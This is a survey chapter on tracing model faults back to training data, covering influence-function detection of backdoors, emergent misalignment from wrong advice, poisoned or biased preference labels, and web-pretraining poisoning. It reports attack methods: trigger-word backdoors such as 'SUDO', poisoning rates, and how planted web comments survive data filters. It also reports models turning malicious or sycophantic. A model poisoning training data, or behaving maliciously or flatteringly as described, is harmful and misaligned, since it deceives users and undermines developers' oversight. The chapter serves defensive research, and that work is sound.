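A year later, much the same team made the backdoor test harder. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 of them, the prompt began with "Review Set" and ended with a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer given was wrong. Another 500 had the same kind of note but began with "Practice Set" and gave the right answer. A method that only detects the trigger will flag both groups, although only the first teaches the model to answer wrongly.

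The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of the prompts that contained both the trigger and the activating context. The researchers used several methods to rank the training data, starting from such answers. The last column of the table shows how many of the harmless trigger examples each method selected.

| Method | What it measures | AUPRC | Harmless trigger examples selected |
|---|---|---|---|
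| TracIn | Score of the answer letter | 0.872 | 0.1% |
| TracIn | Loss on the whole reply | 0.481 | 2.9% |
| LESS | Loss on the whole reply | 0.091 | 8.7% |
| Similar representations | Nothing about the answer | 0.492 | 21.2% |
| Random order | Nothing | 0.105 | 10.2% |

Plain similarity selected twice as many harmless trigger examples as chance would. RepT wasn't in this comparison. Its signature includes information about the reply, but only at the first token. That information might help RepT separate the two groups, but in this dataset every reply began with an explanation, and the wrong letter came at the end.

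TracIn worked well when it measured the right quantity. Deleting the 10% of examples it ranked highest and retraining cut the attack's success rate to 5.3%, almost the same as deleting only the planted examples (5.0%). TracIn's AUPRC was only 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned the backdoor less well.

These results all depend on having seen the backdoor activate, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger won't have. When Li and colleagues instead started from a prompt that wouldn't activate the backdoor, or asked which examples supported the correct answer, no choice of measurement reached an AUPRC above 0.309, and most ranked the examples in close to random order.

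### What counts as the behavior

The gap between TracIn's two results comes from a choice that users of these methods often leave at its default. Li and colleagues define the influence of training example $k$ on a query $q$ as

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the trained model, $\theta_k$ is the model that would result from some change to example $k$, and $B$ is a number that represents the behavior. To use the definition, one has to choose $B$, whether the change deletes the example or gives it more weight, and how the model trains afterward. Different choices measure different effects of the example.

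Two methods can give different answers and both be right, even without approximation error, if they measure effects on different quantities. The researchers computed influence exactly on a small image classifier and ranked the same examples by their effect on the loss and by their effect on the raw score of the correct class. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.41.

For language models, the usual choice for $B$ is the loss averaged over the whole reply. If only the final letter of a 40-token reply is wrong, that letter makes up one fortieth of the average, and the other 39 tokens lead the method toward examples with similar explanations. In another experiment on the science questions, the researchers gave 500 training examples a wrong answer letter and another 500 an explanation that belonged to a different question. Measuring the answer letter found the wrong answers with an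 AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for measuring the explanation. Measuring the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations. Someone tracing an accident can usually see which part of the reply is wrong and choose a $B$ that measures that part.

The choice of what to measure may also explain why TracIn did no better than chance at finding wrong labels in Kessler and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. TracIn's AUROC was 0.501 when they measured the loss on trusted images and 0.716 when they measured the score of the correct class. But the same switch lowered an influence function's AUPRC from 0.535 to 0.421, so no choice was best for every method.

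### Searching the pretraining text

Fine-tuning datasets often contain a few thousand examples, but a language model first learns from billions of words of general text, a stage called pretraining. To test whether influence functions can find the pretraining sentences responsible for a model's behavior, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, needed to know which sentences those were. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and looked for every sentence that had it. They then trained one model on text that included the sentences they found and another on text without them, and kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

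Many influential sentences share the topic or the style of a test sentence without having the property. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the influence on a faulty twin:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^{+}) - I(z, s^{-}).$$

If $s^{+}$ is "The boy hurt himself" and $s^{-}$ is "The boy hurt herself", a training sentence about injured boys has a similar influence on both, so most of that influence cancels out. A developer who sees a wrong output and knows the right one already has such a pair.

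With models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, training sentences with the property usually scored higher on average than those without it, but the top of the list was less reliable. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property, compared with 30% for words like "himself". A simple keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly.

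For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, most of one influence method's top sentences mentioned only one of the two, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. This correction helps reveal planted examples, but it can also produce false leads.

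Facts are also hard to trace to particular sentences. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the models' accuracy on them by less than four percentage points. A false belief that a model learned from the web may therefore not trace back to a small set of documents. A planted trigger phrase should be easier to trace because it probably appears in few other documents. Anyone who knows the phrase should be able to find the planted documents with an ordinary text search instead of an attribution method.

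A developer who does need attribution will get different lists of training examples from different methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods belong to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, or shared words. The researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half of the time, and the predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods belonged to the same family.

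Using a fast keyword search to shortlist examples for a slower gradient method is therefore risky, because the shortlist may leave out the examples the gradient method would have ranked highest. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a stand-in from the same family. They measured only agreement between methods, so we can't tell from their results which family is better at finding faults.

### Wrong advice with effects far from its subject

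A fault can also appear in answers that have nothing to do with the bad data. In 2025, researchers who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code found that it also gave malicious replies to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect replies to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

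Some of the wrong replies were cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Others gave plausible technical detail that contained an error. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment on average, partly because models trained on the cartoonish replies gave more absurd answers, which counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. So an error that a reviewer would easily miss can do at least as much damage as an obvious one.

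The researchers then mixed correct and incorrect replies, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but code required 75%. They say this could happen outside the laboratory through either careless data collection or deliberate poisoning. The evidence for the accidental route is weaker. A model instructed to be wrong wrote all the bad advice, and when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned.

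The mixing experiment also shows that misalignment tests can miss a change inside the model. With 5% bad data, the tests still gave a misalignment score of 0%, but a pattern inside the model had already become clearly more active. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. They suggest that training on wrong advice strengthens such a character, since that makes the wrong advice more likely, and that the model picks up the character's other habits as well.

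Monitoring such features could reveal a symptom before users see one. In this study, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for. When they ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity changed on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize that these four mattered.

### Which wrong advice did it

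In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) traced emergent misalignment to individual training examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time on 44 test questions. For each piece of advice, they estimated how much it pushed the model toward its misaligned answers and away from its aligned ones. To check the estimates, they removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model.

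| Advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The ranking is informative, but deleting the most influential fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place. Even a model trained only on the least influential fifth became misaligned. With so many bad examples in the data, removing some leaves plenty of others that have the same effect.

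Removing the advice that a harmfulness classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change the model's behavior. In a second experiment, half of the advice was good. The classifier separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for the influence scores, but filtering by influence changed the model's behavior at least as much as filtering by the classifier.

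The most influential advice tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, though the correlation was only moderate. This fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that subtle errors did slightly more harm, but the models, data and measurements all differed. Influence also varied between models, so a developer can't rely on a list of dangerous examples made with a different model. The correlation between two models' rankings of the examples was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between two training runs of the same model.

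*Concept Influence* (2026) extends the approach to more kinds of bad data, including mistakes in school mathematics, which look like ordinary accidents. Here too, examples of the same kind differed in how much misalignment they caused.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced persona features in four open models to pretraining web documents about villains, domination and similar themes. Fine-tuning on those documents did not produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The documents may still have helped form the features during pretraining, but a developer who deleted them from a fine-tuning set because they ranked highest would probably not have fixed the misalignment.

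### Acting on the list

Deleting the examples that a method identifies as the cause worked well against the backdoor in the science questions, probably because nothing else in the data trained the model to respond to the trigger. Deletion is less dependable for ordinary behavior, which many examples usually support.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether models admit that a question has no known answer. They used influence functions to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models, then retrained after deleting those examples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak and sometimes went in the wrong direction. When they kept the questions but rewrote the replies to decline to answer, the models declined more often. Rewriting the influential examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, so influence functions were useful for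 choosing which examples to change. For accidental errors, these results favor correcting the example over deleting it.

A developer can sometimes repair a model without finding the cause of its fault. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers caution that light retraining may not remove other kinds of misbehavior.

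## Biased human raters and planted preferences

Preference labels are opinions, so a developer often has no clear error to trace, unlike when a chatbot gives the wrong symbol for silver. If most raters share a bias, a chatbot trained on their choices will learn it, even if no single choice looks like a mistake.

### From comparisons to a score

For each prompt $x$, a rater sees two replies and picks one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for how good reply $y$ is. The loss on one comparison is

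$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\left(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the chosen reply scores two points higher than the other, the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the chosen reply scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of whatever raters tend to choose. The chatbot then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

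### Random disagreement and a shared tilt

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer reply A to reply B. The score gap that fits this is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39 points. If every rater clicks the wrong button a fifth of the time, A wins only 68% of the comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 0.75. With enough comparisons, the reward model will still learn that A is better.

A bias that raters share can reverse the ranking of two replies. Suppose reply A deserves to score one point higher than reply B, but B is 200 words longer and raters unconsciously add one point per 100 extra words. B then leads by one point, and only 27% of raters choose A. Collecting more ratings from the same people makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking, and the chatbot learns to pad its replies.

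The labels alone don't show whether a preference reflects bias. Raters chose the longer reply in 57% of the held-out comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. Some may have been swayed by length, while others may have chosen the longer reply because it had more useful information.

### Flipping labels toward long and flattering replies

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions can detect such bias. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and reversed some of the labels. In one version, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer reply. In the other, they reversed 4.17% to favor the reply that flattered or agreed with the user more, using sycophancy ratings from 1 to 5 given by two language models.

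The researchers trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each version, then estimated how much each training comparison raised or lowered the loss on a trusted set. For length, the trusted set contained 2,629 held-out comparisons in which the rater had preferred the shorter reply. For flattery, it contained 171 in which the rater had preferred the less sycophantic reply. A label that trains the model to score long replies higher raises the loss on the first set, so it gets a high suspicion score.

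| Detector | AUROC, length | AUPRC, length | AUROC, flattery | AUPRC, flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Probability of the recorded label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Distance from the trusted set's average | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Distance to nearby trusted examples | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
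| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

The method in the second row ranks comparisons in the same order as their loss would, so it is equivalent to the simplest label-error detector. It did little better than guessing. The two distance methods failed even though they also had access to the trusted set and the researchers reported results from whichever of the model's layers worked best for each method. They presumably failed because a comparison with a reversed label contains the same kind of text as any other.

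Influence functions were clearly the best of these detectors, but a reviewer using them would still have a lot to read. To catch 80% of the labels flipped toward length, the detector also had to flag about a third of the unflipped ones. Roughly 790 of the 5,500 flagged labels, or one in seven, would be flipped. For flattery, it would be about one in sixteen. People also find flattery hard to judge. When two of the researchers rated 100 replies for sycophancy, their scores had a correlation of only 0.62.

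Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which reply in each pair was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, influence functions caught 5% more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 26% more than Gemini. For flattery, the margins were 15% over GPT-4o and 12% over Gemini. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

### Suspect labels in the original data

The researchers then ran the same method on the original labels. Four people, two of them study authors, judged the 100 most suspect comparisons and 100 random ones without seeing the recorded labels.

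| Comparisons judged | Recorded label wrong | Recorded label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspect for flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is good evidence that the method finds questionable human judgments as well as artificial flips. It doesn't show that length or flattery caused all of those judgments, and more than a third of the suspect labels were right.

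The false alarms arise partly from how the researchers chose the trusted set. A reward model that always preferred the shorter reply would get every comparison in the length set right. A high score therefore indicates that a label pulls the model away from short replies, but an honest label also does this when the longer reply was better.

The same problem showed up when Min and colleagues reversed the most suspect 9.84% of labels in the length version and retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on held-out comparisons where the rater had preferred the shorter reply, but fell from 45% to 38% where the rater had preferred the longer one, so the correction mostly changed which length the model favored. Over all 6,121 held-out comparisons, accuracy went from about 47% to 49%, which is no better than chance and about the same as the model trained on the original labels. The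 corresponding correction for flattery did improve the model, raising accuracy on the two held-out groups together from about 64% to 70%.

### What the trusted set has to contain

Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment with different trusted sets:

| Trusted comparisons | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, rater preferred the shorter reply | 0.800 |
| HelpSteer2, shorter reply rated more helpful | 0.620 |
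| Same dataset, rater preferred the longer reply | 0.202 |

The last row is far below 0.5 because its trusted set shares the bias, which makes the biased labels look helpful. A trusted set with both kinds of comparison worked better than this biased set but worse than the first.

HelpSteer2 is another preference dataset, with prompts from real ChatGPT users and replies from a newer model, whereas Anthropic's prompts are mostly simple questions. The HelpSteer2 set had only 145 comparisons, but its size probably wasn't the problem, since about 50 comparisons from the right dataset were enough. A developer who suspects a particular bias can therefore test for it with only a few dozen comparisons, taken from the same source and chosen so that the better reply goes against that bias.

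Trusted comparisons can also help correct the rater. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, an expert, Alice, labeled 432 comparisons and a less skilled rater, Bob, labeled 8,218. Each chose replies by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Bob rewarded length, while Alice slightly penalized it, and their labels agreed about 73% of the time. The researchers split Bob's labels into a more harmful and a less harmful half, based on their influence on Alice's comparisons, and computed new weights for Bob that best separated the two halves. Agreement rose by 15.8%. Real raters don't follow a formula, so this only shows that influence scores contain information about what a rater gets wrong.

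### When nobody suspects the bias

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular bias can't pick comparisons that oppose it, and a random sample of the labels would share any bias that most raters have. An alternative is to identify what the raters prefer first, then decide whether any of those preferences are faults. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations down into features that people can often describe. The method then looks for features that predict raters' choices, so the developer doesn't have to guess in advance that length or flattery matters.

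The preferences differed a lot across seven datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the raters for HH-RLHF disliked both. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbot replies, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful LMArena examples improved a safety measure by 37% with no loss of general performance.

The method finds consistent preferences but can't determine which ones the chatbot should learn. The researchers still had to decide that a dislike of refusals was harmful and a taste for jokes was not. The method would probably also miss a preference that appears in very few comparisons, as one planted by an attacker usually would.

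### Preferences planted on purpose

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as a rater. The attacker writes harmful requests that end in a secret word, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. The attacker wants a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the word.

The simulation used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the less harmful reply higher.

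| Planted labels | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 planted labels were enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful reply in most triggered comparisons, and testing without the trigger showed no damage. Corrupting the chatbot itself was harder. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the labels were planted, or 3% if the attacker concentrated on one topic, such as murder, or if the developer trained for longer. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own replies, and the attacker can't choose or label them.

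Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason, which they didn't test. Raters often disagree, so training on their ratings has to tolerate accidental labeling errors, and that tolerance may also protect against small attacks. Rando and Tramèr didn't try any detector either, and they note that searching for harmful prompts wouldn't work because this kind of data is supposed to contain them.

DPO has no separate reinforcement learning stage, so it may offer less protection. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to backdoor a model trained with DPO. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) attacked 22 models, mostly using DPO. In one attack, they rewrote the preferred reply in 3% of the comparisons to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. When the prompt ended with the trigger, the ordinary question "What do you think?", mentions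 of the four subjects rose by an average of 82 percentage points in the most vulnerable model and by less than one point in the least vulnerable. Larger models weren't consistently safer.

According to the fitted curve for Llama-3-8B, each additional percentage point of poisoned data made mentions of Tesla about four times as frequent. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) also found that poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to make a model mention a chosen subject in a positive or negative tone.

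An attacker can also plant the same preferences that biased raters have. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that makes a chatbot write unusually long replies when the prompt starts with a trigger word. Min and colleagues' trusted set of short preferred replies might not reveal the attack, because none of the prompts in the set would contain the trigger word.

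### Defenses built for noise, tried on attacks

In their second attack, Fu and colleagues reversed labels to make models less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions when the trigger was present. To make the reversals hard to notice, they picked comparisons in which the two replies were about equally good overall but differed in the targeted quality. Honest raters disagree most about such near-ties, so a reversed label looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

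One training method they tried against this kind of attack was rDPO, which researchers designed for accidental label noise. It assumes that chance flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$ and corrects the loss accordingly:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{recorded label}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the assumption holds, the errors cancel out and the average equals the loss on the correct labels. rDPO barely helped against the attack. The trigger lowered the quality of replies by an average of 28.6 points with rDPO and 30.0 with ordinary DPO. IPO, a method meant to reduce overfitting, did better, with a drop of 22.7 points.

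rDPO fails because it corrects for random flips, while the attacker's flips are concentrated on triggered prompts, where nearly every label is wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula sets the loss on such a label to 1.125 times the loss for the attacker's choice minus 0.125 times the loss for the right one, so the model still learns the attacker's choice. A bias that raters share causes the same problem. If raters almost always choose the longer reply when the shorter one is slightly better, the errors are concentrated in those comparisons, and a correction for random flips won't remove them.

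A quality filter did much better. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of comparisons that scored highest for instruction-following, then trained Llama-3-8B on them. The drop in helpfulness caused by the trigger shrank from 48 points to 8. They don't report how many planted comparisons the filter removed, and training on so much less data could have weakened the backdoor by itself. Screening the model's replies with a safety filter made almost no difference, since an unhelpful reply usually isn't unsafe.

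Detectors that rely on the reward model have trouble with attacks too. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) planted preferences in the training of image generators and looked for comparisons with unusual reward scores. The two scores had AUROCs of 0.657 and 0.670, and at a false positive rate of 5% they caught at most 8.6% of the planted comparisons. Min and colleagues got similarly weak AUROCs (0.616 and 0.585) when they ranked their flipped labels by probability. The data and attacks were very different, but in both cases the reward model had been trained on the labels it was supposed to detect.

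No detector of bad preference labels seems to have been tested on both planted and accidental corruption. Min and colleagues come closest. They flipped labels on purpose, and an attacker who wanted longer replies for everyone, without a trigger, could have produced the same dataset. They also checked the original human labels, but they didn't test a trigger or an attacker who picks the most damaging flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how to reproduce a poisoned dataset's effect with fewer flips. Adding new comparisons can be less efficient, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need to add many.

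*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that should withstand a limited number of flipped preference labels, including flips chosen by an attacker. A bias shared by most raters would probably flip more labels than these versions can withstand.

Developers can avoid both problems where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on such rule-based rewards uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. This training also avoids rater bias because it doesn't use human raters. But nobody has a rule that reliably checks whether a reply is tactful or too flattering.

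### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an accidentally biased update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their feedback probably made the problem worse. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may really have liked it, so the label isn't wrong in the usual sense.

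OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the model. Over the next two days, staff monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

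So people found the fault by observing the model's behavior, not by inspecting the feedback data. Searching that data with influence functions would have required a trusted set of examples that opposed flattery, so somebody would have had to think of flattery first. OpenAI had discussed the risk before, but added a release test for it only after the fault was found.

Somebody could also cause such a shift deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate replies. The user gets the model to produce the desired statement some of the time, then rates replies up when they contain it and down when they don't. A few hundred of these ratings had a measurable effect, even when mixed with honest feedback, and the model later made the statement in unrelated conversations. Each rating is recorded as a user's opinion, as in the GPT-4o case.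 Repeated prompts or accounts might still reveal a group of malicious ratings, but checking for them wouldn't catch the bias from millions of sincere users who like being flattered.

### Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

A later accident involved a reward signal that favored a few odd words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word asked that a check of the model's verbal habits include it. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it became much larger with GPT-5.4.

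OpenAI traced the mentions of "goblin" by looking at where they appeared. Replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions, a rate about 78 times as high as in the rest. Staff then compared replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to replies containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

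The Nerdy instructions worked somewhat like a trigger, but the habit spread beyond them. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. Planted behavior can also spread beyond its original trigger. Fu and colleagues trained models to be unhelpful when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and the models were also unhelpful for 2026 and 2027, which had never appeared in training. An attacker would usually want to avoid such spreading because it makes discovery more likely, just as it helped users and staff notice the goblin problem.

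OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex. The search for creature words also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

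## Scraping errors and planted documents in web text

OpenAI could search its training data for creature words because people had already noticed the goblins. A developer collecting web text for pretraining usually has no suspicious word to search for and too many documents to read. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

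Developers therefore run web text through a series of automatic filters, which they built mostly to remove accidental faults such as leftover menus, copied pages and spam. Anyone can put text on the web, so planted documents go through the same filters. The order varies, but a typical pipeline has five steps:

1. Extract plain text from the page.
2. Identify the language and keep only the wanted ones.
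3. Remove duplicates.
4. Score the quality of the text, using fixed rules, a trained classifier or both.
5. Remove toxic or otherwise unwanted content.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted reader comment would get through the filters used for Olmo 3. They replaced the real comments on archived pages with short planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through the pipeline. They posted nothing on live websites.

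| Condition | Share that meets it |
|---|---|
| The page has reader comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Each share applies to what is left after the previous row, so multiplying them gives 0.13% of all pages. Removing duplicates made no difference. At that rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. The estimate covers a single pipeline, and some sites with comment sections would block an automated comment.

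Once a comment was on a page, it had about a 4% chance of reaching the training data. This low rate is weak evidence that the filters protect against planted comments, because they rejected most pages whatever the comments contained. Pages with their original comments passed the filters in the last three rows only 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The filters keep or discard whole documents, so a planted comment on a good page usually gets through too.

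### A phrase that came from misreading a page

Extraction removes menus, buttons and other material outside the main text. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in archived pages, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Common Crawl doesn't run them, which keeps both ordinary ads and any text planted through ad networks out of the data. Ads that a site writes into its own pages can still get through. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes an extra filter that deletes individual lines of advertising, navigation and boilerplate left after the earlier steps.

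Converting documents to text can also create faults. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no scientific meaning, but by April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s. The software that digitized them had read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase turned up again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

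Snoswell and colleagues tested which language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original articles to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had learned it too. The researchers compared what developers had disclosed about their training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

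That conclusion is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Also, the prompts came from the misread articles, so a model could have continued them from memory even if it was unlikely to use the phrase elsewhere.

The later steps of a pipeline would probably have let the phrase through, because the text around it is correct, nontoxic scientific English and few copies exist. A keyword filter could remove the phrase now, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would also delete articles explaining the mistake. A planted phrase in an otherwise good document would be equally hard to catch before somebody knew what to search for.

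### Language filters and garbled text

A language filter estimates the probability that a document is in a given language. Olmo 3 and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) both keep only documents with an English probability above 0.65, which removed 4.00% of the text in Blu-WERP. These filters rely on a language's words and letter patterns, so nonsense made from English words can pass.

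In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that people use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They searched two monthly crawls and found 36 archived pages from the maze, only one of which had ended up in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. That page contained the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. English text that a scanner had accidentally scrambled would probably pass the filter too.

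Language filter mistakes are more serious for smaller languages, because a few misidentified pages can outnumber the real ones. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues manually checked samples from 205 single-language collections in five public web datasets. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others less than half of the sentences were acceptable. Some collections had the wrong language label.

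Graf and colleagues suspect that smaller languages are also easier to poison, because an attacker would need less text to make up a large share of the available data. They didn't measure this. If they are right, the languages with the most accidental corruption are also the most exposed to attacks, and a developer with little clean text to compare against would have trouble detecting either.

### What duplicate removal catches

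Olmo 3's pipeline removes exact copies first, then near-copies, then passages that repeat within the remaining documents. To find near-copies, it uses a method called MinHash, which treats each document as a set of short, overlapping word sequences. For two documents with sets $A$ and $B$, it estimates the share of sequences they have in common:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The method uses a fixed calculation to turn each sequence into a number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability $J$, so repeating this with many different calculations gives a good estimate of $J$ without comparing the full texts.

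A 500-word page has 496 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle changes five of them, so the two versions share 491 of their 501 distinct sequences, and their Jaccard similarity $J$ is 0.98. Two articles that make the same false claim in different words share almost no sequences, so $J$ is close to zero. Duplicate removal therefore catches wording repeated by a website template or an attacker, but misses the same claim when it is reworded.

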